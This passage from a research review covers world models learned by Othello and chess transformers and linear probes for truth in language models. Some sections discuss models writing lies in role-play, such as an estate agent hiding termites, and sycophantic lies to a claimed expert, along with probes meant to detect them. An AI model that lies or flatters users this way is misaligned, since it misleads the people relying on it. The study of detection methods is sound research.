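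Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two networks from the original Othello study, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. For compression, they took pairs of games that reached the same position and sampled 30 continuations that the network would allow after the first game. A pair scored zero if the network gave any move in those continuations a probability of 1% or less after the second game. For distinction, they measured recall, the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network also treats as distinguishing, and precision, the share of continuations it treats as distinguishing that truly are. They also had the networks play whole games while replacing some of the networks' moves with other legal moves chosen at random, which they call detours.

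| | Random games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Distinction, recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Fully legal games, no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Fully legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 99% | 66% |
| Fully legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 97% | 5% |

The network trained on random games performed almost perfectly, so whatever local rules it uses together produce coherent behaviour. But the detours were an easy test for this network, because all legal moves were equally likely in its training games. Li and colleagues' experiments, which edited the board into impossible positions, are better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar positions.

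The championship network did very badly. Its compression score of zero may exaggerate the problem, since a network that predicts expert play might give a poor but legal move a probability slightly above 1% in one context and slightly below 1% in another. But this cannot explain the detour results, because there the network's top-ranked moves became illegal. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 45% of 60-move games would include at least one, so the network made an illegal move in roughly three-quarters of the games with a detour.

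Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. When the training routes were shortest paths, a linear probe could read the current intersection 91% of the time. The network still scored only 0.10 on compression, so an accurate probe does not guarantee that a network treats equivalent situations alike.

### What carries over to new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied a more demanding test. Physicists can use Newton's laws to describe orbits and also to answer new questions, such as questions about forces. A network that has learned a world model should likewise use it when learning a new task from a few examples. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to output the gravitational force. Its answers did not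 follow Newton's law. The formula that best fitted them was different for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of the five formulas made physical sense.

For Othello, they trained a new 12-layer transformer on 20 million games. They then randomly labelled each of a set of boards 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled move sequences, and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 labellings. If the network relies on the board, two sequences that reach the same board should always get the same prediction, and sequences that reach different boards should often get different ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the network scored 0.703 for the first property and 0.624 for the second. A transformer with random initial weights scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning Othello had not improved either score.

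The network was especially likely to give two different boards the same prediction if they had the same legal moves. In a related experiment, models trained further to output the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these models recover "enough of" the board to find the next move.

The labelling test and the probes that read almost every square measure different things, so their results may be compatible even though they seem to conflict. A probe tests whether the board can be read from the activations, whatever else they contain. The labelling test shows which patterns the network relies on when 100 examples could fit many, and these could involve the last move, the move number or the legal moves, which the activations also contain. Because the labels are random, one board's label also gives no information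 about a similar board's label, which makes this an odd task to learn from knowledge of Othello.

The same paper reports three tasks that depend on the board more naturally, and earlier training on Othello helped a good deal with these. Accuracy at telling which colour had more discs rose from 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch to 95.6% for one that had learned Othello. It rose from 85.5% to 96.5% for comparing black's discs in the top and bottom halves of the board, and from 96.7% to 99.6% for a question about discs on the edges. Information about the board therefore carries over to new tasks, even though the network has no strong tendency to base its answers on the exact position.

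### Real games, other models and other rules

The failure of the championship network raised the possibility that networks learn a coherent board only from artificial data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected instead that the network had seen too few games, about 133,000. He trained transformers to predict the transcripts of 16 million chess games that people had played online, one character at a time. The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights.

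To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen found a piece that it was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from its activations. Before the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, because it often tried to move the missing piece. After the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edits were imprecise, and in one example deleting a pawn made the other pawns less distinct. The result still shows that a network can represent and use a board after learning only from human games.

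The chess network also tracked the players' strength. A probe on its activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a network with random weights. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" direction raised the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. This skill tracking affects the compression test because two transcripts that reach the same position may suggest players of different strength, and a good predictor of human moves should then make different predictions. A low compression score for such a network would not by itself show that it had lost track of the board.

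*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models, from GPT-2 to models with about 7 billion parameters. After training on nearly 24 million random games, all of them chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Versions pretrained on ordinary text generally did no better than those trained only on Othello. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate for the Othello-only versions rose to between 2.8% and 5.5%. Two separate 0.1% chances of error would give a rate of only about 0.2%. The higher rate also fits poorly with the near-perfect complete games in the detour test.

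They also fitted a map from one model's activations to another's, and found average similarities of 74–93% on random games when they gave the fitting procedure matched pairs. This is probably weaker evidence for a shared world model than the original probes, though they consider it stronger. Two networks' activations could match because both record the moves or the stage of the game, and the models compared were trained on only 20,000 games. Models with that much training chose illegal moves 24–38% of the time on random games, so whatever they shared was not enough for reliable play.

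Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) address the question about rules more directly in *MetaOthello* by training single networks on two games at once. One variant follows the rules of ordinary Othello, except that when a move traps three or more discs in a line, only the two at the ends flip. Another removes trapped discs from the board and has looser conditions for a legal move. A third is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

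The networks shared a board representation across games. Probe directions from one game could edit the board in a game with different rules nearly as well as that game's own directions. When the tokens for the squares were scrambled, the two sets of directions had a similarity of only 0.03, but a single rotation per layer raised it to 0.98. The same procedure raised the similarity of random directions only to 0.68. The network had evidently learned a layout that does not depend on which token stands for which square.

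Many openings are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the variant that flips only the end discs, but they lead to different boards in the two games. Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit in the middle layers that estimates which game is being played. They steered this circuit on ambiguous openings and measured the probability the network gave to moves that only one of the games allows. Ordinary Othello's share of that probability was 0.48 without steering and 0.68 or 0.01 with it, depending on the direction. Steering another attention head in the same layer had no effect. The network can therefore switch between rule systems while representing the board in the same form.

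A network trained on both ordinary Othello and a disc-removing variant does not necessarily represent each game's rules in a general form. The circuit writes its signal on individual squares, most strongly on those where the two boards are most likely to differ, which would also fit a collection of local rules with a switch between games. The second board also disappears when training gives little reason to keep it. Long openings that are legal in both games almost never come up in the variant's random games, and on these openings a probe for the variant's board was only about 67% accurate, compared with 99% for the ordinary board. All of these networks were the same size and trained on an equal mix of two games, so it is unclear how larger models handle many sets of rules.

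### Rival definitions of a world model

None of this work overturns the finding that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to choose moves. Karvonen's experiments extend that finding to chess and to games between people, and the MetaOthello experiments extend it to other rules. The remaining disagreement is partly about the phrase "world model", which *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes as often vaguely defined.

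Chawla and colleagues, like the original Othello work, treat an internal representation of the state as enough for a world model, so by their standard Othello-GPT has one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar view. The 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues instead judges a model by its behaviour, requiring it to allow all the legal sequences and no others. The network trained on random games nearly meets this condition, but the one trained on championship games does not. Their 2025 paper adds that a model must use the state to extrapolate when it learns something new. Even a transformer that almost always makes legal moves did poorly on that test.

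Under other definitions, a world model must include the rules of the game as well as the position. Yuan and Søgaard say that a world model is ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. In Othello, updating the represented board for a move would then give the same result as making the move on a real board and representing the new position. In reinforcement learning, a world model is usually a component that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Othello-GPT probably has no such component, because its layers cannot feed one finished board into the calculation of the next.

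The network has partly learned the rules. The transcripts do not mark when a player has to pass, so the network has to infer this from the position. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that its top-ranked move was still legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, argue that a world model must include how states change. They found that linear probes could separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping nothing, and playing out of turn. They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. They leave for later work the question of whether changing the information their probes read would make the network break a particular rule.

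## 2022–2024: The search for an internal representation of truth

Othello-GPT learned only from legal games, but language models learn from text that contains many false statements, and they also write false statements themselves. From late 2022, researchers asked whether a model that writes something false represents it internally as false. If it does, a probe could flag false statements even when the model's answers present them as true. If not, the model is mistaken, like a person who has misremembered a date.

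Asking a model questions cannot settle whether it has an internal representation of truth. It can produce the kind of reply its training favours without using any record of what is true, and a cleverer question only gives it different text to respond to. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, conclude that no prompt gets outside this "language game". Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that training can also lead to false answers: a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one rewarded for text people rate highly may learn to make errors the raters cannot detect.

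A model that can tell true sentences from false ones will predict the next words better, which gives some reason to expect models to keep track of truth. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) observe that a text containing "The sun orbits the Earth" will probably go on to call this an old misconception, while one containing "The Earth orbits the sun" will probably move on to other planets. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that sceptics who think a system built only to predict text cannot be sensitive to truth are confusing the system's goal with its means. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, but people still track the truth in many matters because it helps.

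A model might also write a sentence that it represents as false without anything like an intention to deceive. It chooses one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones. When Azaria and Mitchell gave GPT-4 the words "Pluto is the smallest", it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest. "Smallest" is a natural word to write about Pluto, but it leaves few true ways to finish the sentence. The model's activations could represent the sentence as false at the full stop, when it is too late to change it.

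### Training on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They ran each statement through a model, saved an activation, and trained a classifier with three hidden layers to predict from it whether the statement was true. Each time, they trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not do well just by learning facts about the training topics.

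At the best layer, the classifier's accuracy averaged 71% on Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA2-7b, where it ranged from 69% for statements about elements to 92% for statements about cities. OPT-6.7b itself averaged only 54% when Azaria and Mitchell gave it a few labelled examples and asked whether a statement was true. The classifier's ratings did not simply track the probability the model assigned to each sentence. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", but the classifier rated the first 3% likely to be true and the second 62%.

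Azaria and Mitchell also tested the classifier on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written itself, the test closest to the original question. Using the best layer, it classified only 64% correctly, or 71% after they used some of the statements to choose a better cut-off between true and false.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the method on LLaMA 30b with similar results and then tested statements containing "not". The table gives accuracy at three of the model's 60 layers.

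| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts, with no negated statements added to training | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, after training on the original facts and on negated company statements | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 37% means the probe was systematically wrong. It seems to have tracked something that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. This could be how closely the things mentioned are associated, since "Paris" and "France" are just as closely associated in "Paris is not in France". Azaria and Mitchell's own examples could not have revealed the problem. They published the classifier's ratings for a short list of sentences, and the only two with a negation, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston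 is not an actress", are both false.

Training on more negated sentences might fix this failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann expect others. To train a probe, researchers need statements whose truth is beyond dispute. Among such statements, being true coincides almost perfectly with being commonly believed, easy to verify online or accepted by scientists, so a probe that detected any of these properties would score just as well. They compare this to an image classifier trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand, which then labels a cow on a beach as a camel. These properties no longer coincide on disputed questions, such as whether a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment, but nobody can supply the true-or-false labels for those.

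### Searching without labels

Burns and colleagues had already proposed a method that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search. It turns each yes–no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one text in each pair is true. The obvious difference between them is the last word, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". It then trains a linear probe p, which assigns each text a probability of being true, to minimise the average over all pairs of

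loss = (p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

where x+ is the "Yes" text and x− the "No" text. The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises hedging, and without it the probe could answer 0.5 every time.

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the second is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. Giving both answers 0.5 would produce a loss of 0.25, and giving both 0 would produce a loss of 1. To get a single answer, the method averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85. A probe that gave every wrong answer 1 and every right answer 0 would also have a loss of zero, so Burns and colleagues measured accuracy with the probe's answers both as given and reversed, and used the higher figure. The lowest possible score is therefore 50%.

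On ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging film reviews and completing stories, the method's accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after correcting for bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

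The probe still recovered correct answers that were missing from UnifiedQA's output, but the experiment is weak evidence about how a model represents statements it is deliberately getting wrong. A prefix of *correctly* answered questions had much the same effect as a prefix of incorrectly answered ones, so the unusual format may have caused the errors, rather than the false answers leading the model to write more of them.

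A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that exactly one text in each pair has, although Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. If the probe gives the text with the property a 1 and the other a 0, the loss is (1 − (1 − 0))² + min(1, 0)² = 0. "Most people believe this" is such a property wherever most people hold a view. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that the loss can be zero even if the questions are sorted into two groups at random and the probe answers "Yes" to everything in one group and "No" to everything in the other.

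The theorem shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe can only learn properties that are easy to read from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which property it learns in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted which word had been added with 100% accuracy.

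A more natural version introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and stated her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word Alice used matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than anyone's opinion.

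That explanation doesn't apply to another experiment, because Alice never states a view on the text being classified. The prompt's examples show only that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, nearly half the probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, although they did well on other topics. Two simpler label-free methods remained accurate, so the effect was less general than in the other two experiments.

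A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained information about the right answers. Without labels, though, nothing in the method favored that information over a more prominent feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also questions the assumption that knowledge will be the most salient feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that further consistency conditions would solve the problem, because a model of internet text benefits from representing what various groups and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Researchers are still working on label-free methods, as in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026).

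Levinstein and Herrmann had found a similar failure with simple statements and their negations. On LLaMA 30b, probes trained without labels reached a very low loss but only 50–57% accuracy. In two of the three layers reported, the probes had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation, even though subtracting the average activation for each kind of sentence should have hidden this. These probes had a hidden layer of 100 units, which probably helped them detect the negations. A linear probe could not have done so as easily, because after the subtraction its weighted sum has the same average for both kinds of sentence.

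### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the earlier datasets had partly caused the negation problem. They wrote simple, unambiguous statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "[x] is larger than [y]", along with versions containing "not", "and" and "or". They studied three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2.

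In "The Geometry of Truth" (2023), Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find where a model stores its verdict on a statement. They gave the model a prompt with some statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, ending with "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for the model to label. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied its activations into the first run one at a time. As expected, changing the activations at the city's name and at the final token affected the verdict. Changing those at the end of the statement and its full stop also affected it. The model seems to summarise what it has just read at these positions, so they looked for a representation of truth there.

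Their preferred probe is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, a method often used for steering. Standard training can find a direction that classifies well but steers poorly. Suppose truth moves activations along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature, such as a formal style, moves them along (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) detect truth and ignore style, because a change of (1, 1) adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the weighted sum. But (1, −1) equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it to an activation would also make the style less formal. If formal style is equally common among true and false statements, subtracting the averages gives a multiple of (1, 0), the truth direction.

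In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on statements comparing two numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The two kinds of statement have little in common apart from being true or false. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were only detecting how likely the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, so in negated statements likely text tends to be false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of negated statements.

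They then added the truth direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They measured the effect on the difference between the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE:

effect = (difference after adding − usual difference for false) / (usual difference for true − usual difference for false)

Suppose the difference is usually −0.60 for false statements and +0.60 for true ones, and adding the direction raises it to +0.42 for false statements. The effect is then (0.42 + 0.60) / 1.20 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. A matching formula covers changes from true to false. The table shows some of the results, all for statements about Spanish words.

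| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements, difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City statements and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements and negations, standard training with labels | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City statements and negations, label-free method | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
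| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The results are strong evidence that the model uses something along these directions to label statements true or false. The last row makes it less certain that this something represents truth. The direction for likely text classified true and false statements badly on several datasets, but adding it still had much of the effect of adding the truth directions. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this. In the Spanish statements they used, truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95, so a direction that made false statements seem more plausible would have had much the same effect as a truth direction. Repeating the experiment on negated statements, where truth and likelihood diverge, would have been a better test.

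Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they used only uncontroversial statements, they could not distinguish being true from being commonly believed or easy to verify. They also suggest that a model might represent both truth and "close association", and that the two would agree on plain statements but conflict on negated ones. Training a probe on both kinds of statement would then help it ignore association.

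### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned a similar idea into a formula. They describe the activation for a statement as

activation = average for that kind of statement + t × G + t × s × P

where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. G is a general truth direction. P also separates true from false, but it reverses when the statement contains "not".

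| Statement | t | s | Departure from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | G + P |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | −G − P |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | G − P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −G + P |

This accounts for the failures under negation. A probe trained only on plain statements learns the direction G + P. On negated statements, the gap between its scores for true and false ones is

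(G + P) · 2(G − P) = 2(|G|² − |P|²)

If G and P are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe performs at chance. If P is longer, the gap is negative and the probe mislabels most statements, as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did. P also has the same sign for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", as would a direction that represented close association between the two places.

Bürger and colleagues mainly studied LLaMA3-8B, and found the same two-dimensional pattern in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA2 models. Their classifier uses G together with a direction that distinguishes negated statements from plain ones. It was 94% accurate on topics left out of its training, while an ordinary linear probe trained on both kinds of statement scored 95%. The theory explains why probes need negated examples, but the classifier was no more accurate than a probe trained with them. The label-free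 method averaged 85% with pairs of plain and negated statements, much better than on LLaMA 30b, though its results varied widely between runs.

The new classifier did outperform the ordinary probe on a harder test. LLaMA3-8B played roles such as an estate agent asked about pests in a house, with or without a hidden termite problem and a sales target. Bürger and colleagues selected 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies. Their classifier, trained only on simple factual statements, sorted them with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for the ordinary probe. The result is encouraging, but the prompts that invited lies also described the house and the agent's motives differently, and the classifier may have been partly responding to those differences.

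G may not capture everything that separates true statements from false ones. After Bürger and colleagues removed the G and P directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it did not transfer to other topics. They did not test whether changing G or P would change what the model writes.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the model did not necessarily know better. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined how often the evidence supports saying that it did. They compared linear probes with the direct answers of two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were always more accurate on average, but the margin ranged from under 1 percentage point on general yes–no questions to more than 20 for GPT-J on CREAK, a set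 of true and false claims.

They distinguish three sorts of disagreement. In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure, so the probe may perform better only because its confidence matches its accuracy more closely. In heterogeneity, the probe and the direct answer each do better on different questions. They reserve "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the answer is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, though even these cases would not show that the model intended to mislead. For example, when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, GPT-type models might give "yes" a probability of 0.7, while the probe gives that answer only a 0.1 chance of being correct.

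Only CREAK produced many such cases, and the probe also made many errors on it. The direct answers there were barely better than chance, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would have changed the result. On the other two datasets, most disagreements involved a low-confidence probe prediction or a low-confidence answer. A suitably weighted average of the probe's and the answers' probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons. The answers therefore drew on some information in the model that the linear probe missed.

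The comparison was also uneven, because the probes had been trained on many labelled questions and the models on none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its direct answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe still led by 1.7 points on the yes–no questions. Much of the gap that first suggested hidden knowledge may therefore come from the probes' training.

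### What would make a truth direction a belief

A probe that reads a model's activations may be accurate without measuring what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who relies on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster predicts the opposite of what he says and does very well. Her predictions depend entirely on his advice, but they don't match his beliefs. Training a probe on correct labels similarly favors correcting the model's mistakes.

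In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for treating a model's internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These are matters of degree, and the more fully a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Decision theorists often infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept, but this method is hard to apply to a language model, which cannot collect winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein do not reject accounts on which belief is a pattern of behaviour, but they examine a model's activations because these are fully open to inspection, while its behaviour is limited to text.

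**Accuracy** is required only where the model ought to have true beliefs, such as on familiar facts in its training data. The reason for the requirement is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. The best probes of 2023 and 2024 met it on simple statements. A probe for what most people believe would also meet it, so Herrmann and Levinstein do not treat accuracy as enough.

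**Coherence** means that the representation should be logically consistent and stay the same when a statement is reworded. A model that represents "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also represent "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true, and the negation as false. Bürger and colleagues' general direction did fairly well on this criterion, since it also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for German translations. Coherent degrees of belief must also obey the laws of probability, and the label-free method gives misleading evidence about this. A probe that assigns 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation has a loss of 0.16, while one that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the model is.

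**Uniformity** requires that the same representation, read in the same way, work for different subjects. LLaMA-2-13B does not meet this requirement on Marks and Tegmark's number statements, because true and false statements separate in one direction for "larger than" and in the opposite direction for "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement separate in the same direction. This suggests that larger models develop a more general representation of truth, although the evidence comes from only three models in one family.

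**Use** requires the model to rely on the distinction between true and false when deciding what to write. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are the best evidence for this, but they changed only the verdicts of a model that had been told to label statements TRUE or FALSE. A model could work out a verdict when a task requires one and ignore it when writing an ordinary answer. The interventions also don't establish whether the model was using truth or plausibility.

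By mid-2024, there was good evidence that several models carried information separating simple true statements from false ones, across topics and under negation. It was not settled whether this information amounted to the models' beliefs. Testing that would require cases where what a model has learned differs from what is true or commonly believed. Researchers later created some of these cases by training false facts into models.

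## 2025–2026: Truth probes tested as evidence of belief and lying

The probes that Bürger and colleagues trained on simple factual statements in 2024 could also distinguish lies from honest replies in role-play conversations, where the lie always came at the end. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) tested whether the lie's position mattered. They turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations ending with an assistant's true or false reply, then made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk after the reply. They prepared the replies in advance, so the two models, Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, did not generate the falsehoods themselves.

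Linear probes trained on the bare statements worked well on the short conversations but poorly on the longer ones, and probes trained on short conversations also did poorly on the longer ones. All these probes read the activation at the final token, which comes some way after the falsehood in the longer conversations. When Ichmoukhamedov and Martens ended every conversation with a request to consider whether it contained a lie, probes transferred much better from short conversations to long ones. A request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the difficulty was that the conversations ended differently. The larger gain from the request about lying suggests that a model doesn't carry a judgment about the truth of everything it has read forward to each new token, but can produce one when prompted.

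### One truth direction or several

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues that the information these probes read depends on the task. It compares probes that separate right from wrong answers on different tasks, such as trivia, biomedical questions and mathematics. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs of probes scored below 0.5. The main exception was the pair trained on two general-knowledge datasets, which scored above 0.7. A probe trained on one of these datasets also worked well on the other.

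*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found much better transfer in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on one type of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) also worked on the other four. The probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that false statements were the expected ones. The average AUROC in these two cases was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. But a single linear probe trained on all the data did well in every case, so a direction that works across tasks can exist even when probes trained on one task don't find it.

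Ying and colleagues also show that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two probes read the same thing. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and across the test statements the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of only 0.0001. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, but they rank the statements in almost the same order, because the second number hardly changes. Their alternative takes the variances into account:

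similarity = (a · Σb) / √((a · Σa) × (b · Σb))

Here a and b are the two sets of weights, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. In the example, the result is 0.9975 / 1.0025, or 0.995. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. This is partly expected, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. Nearly perpendicular probes are therefore weak evidence for separate notions of truth, and poor transfer is better evidence.

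A model may not use a general direction even if one exists. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B along several directions while it answered factual questions, and measured the log ratio of the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. Steering along directions specific to one kind of statement raised the log ratio by 0.05 on average, a factor of only about 1.05 in the ratio itself. Steering along the general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. They suggest that the general probe may be adding up several narrower signals, and that the model's answers depend only on those signals.

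How well a truth probe works also depends on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such statements but got almost all the negated ones backwards. By the middle layers, they worked on both. The direction that reverses under negation, one of the two that Bürger and colleagues found, dominates in early layers. The two directions are about equally strong at layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, and the general one dominates later. The two-direction pattern therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing of a sentence.

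Poulis and colleagues also found cases where probes performed poorly. A probe trained on claims about how many of five listed cities are in Germany scored 0.82 on such claims, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the five-city lists. For equations with three arithmetic operations, even a probe trained on such equations scored only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. They did not check whether the model could tell if these equations were correct. If it could not, a probe for what the model takes to be true ought to fail on them.

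### How a truth direction could arise

Language models are trained without labels for which statements are true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that models learn to track truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a sentence calling the moon landing a hoax. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were about twice as likely as chance would predict to both be labelled as certainly not having happened. This is indirect support at best, because a report that something did not happen is not itself a false statement.

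The main evidence comes from small transformers trained on sequences such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In 99% of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A one-layer network memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches, and at first predicted them confidently even after a false pair. A linear probe could not separate true pairs from false ones until about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the correct second attribute when the first was wrong.

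The network compares the attribute it has memorised for France with the one it has just read by subtracting the second from the first. If they match, much of the sum cancels, leaving a smaller activation. The next step rescales every activation to a standard size, which magnifies whatever is left, including the prediction of the next attribute. This rescaling makes the network more confident after a true pair than after a false one, and it also makes the two kinds of pair linearly separable.

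Llama-3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts, though Ravfogel and colleagues do not claim that it uses the same mechanism. In one comparison, putting false sentences before a statement instead of true ones made the correct ending about 4.5 times less likely. Adding the average difference between true and false activations tended to make the correct ending more likely again. This goes further than Marks and Tegmark's interventions because the model was completing sentences instead of labelling them. But the result covers only statements about which languages people speak, and it doesn't rule out that the model is tracking plausibility instead of truth either.

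### Implanted facts

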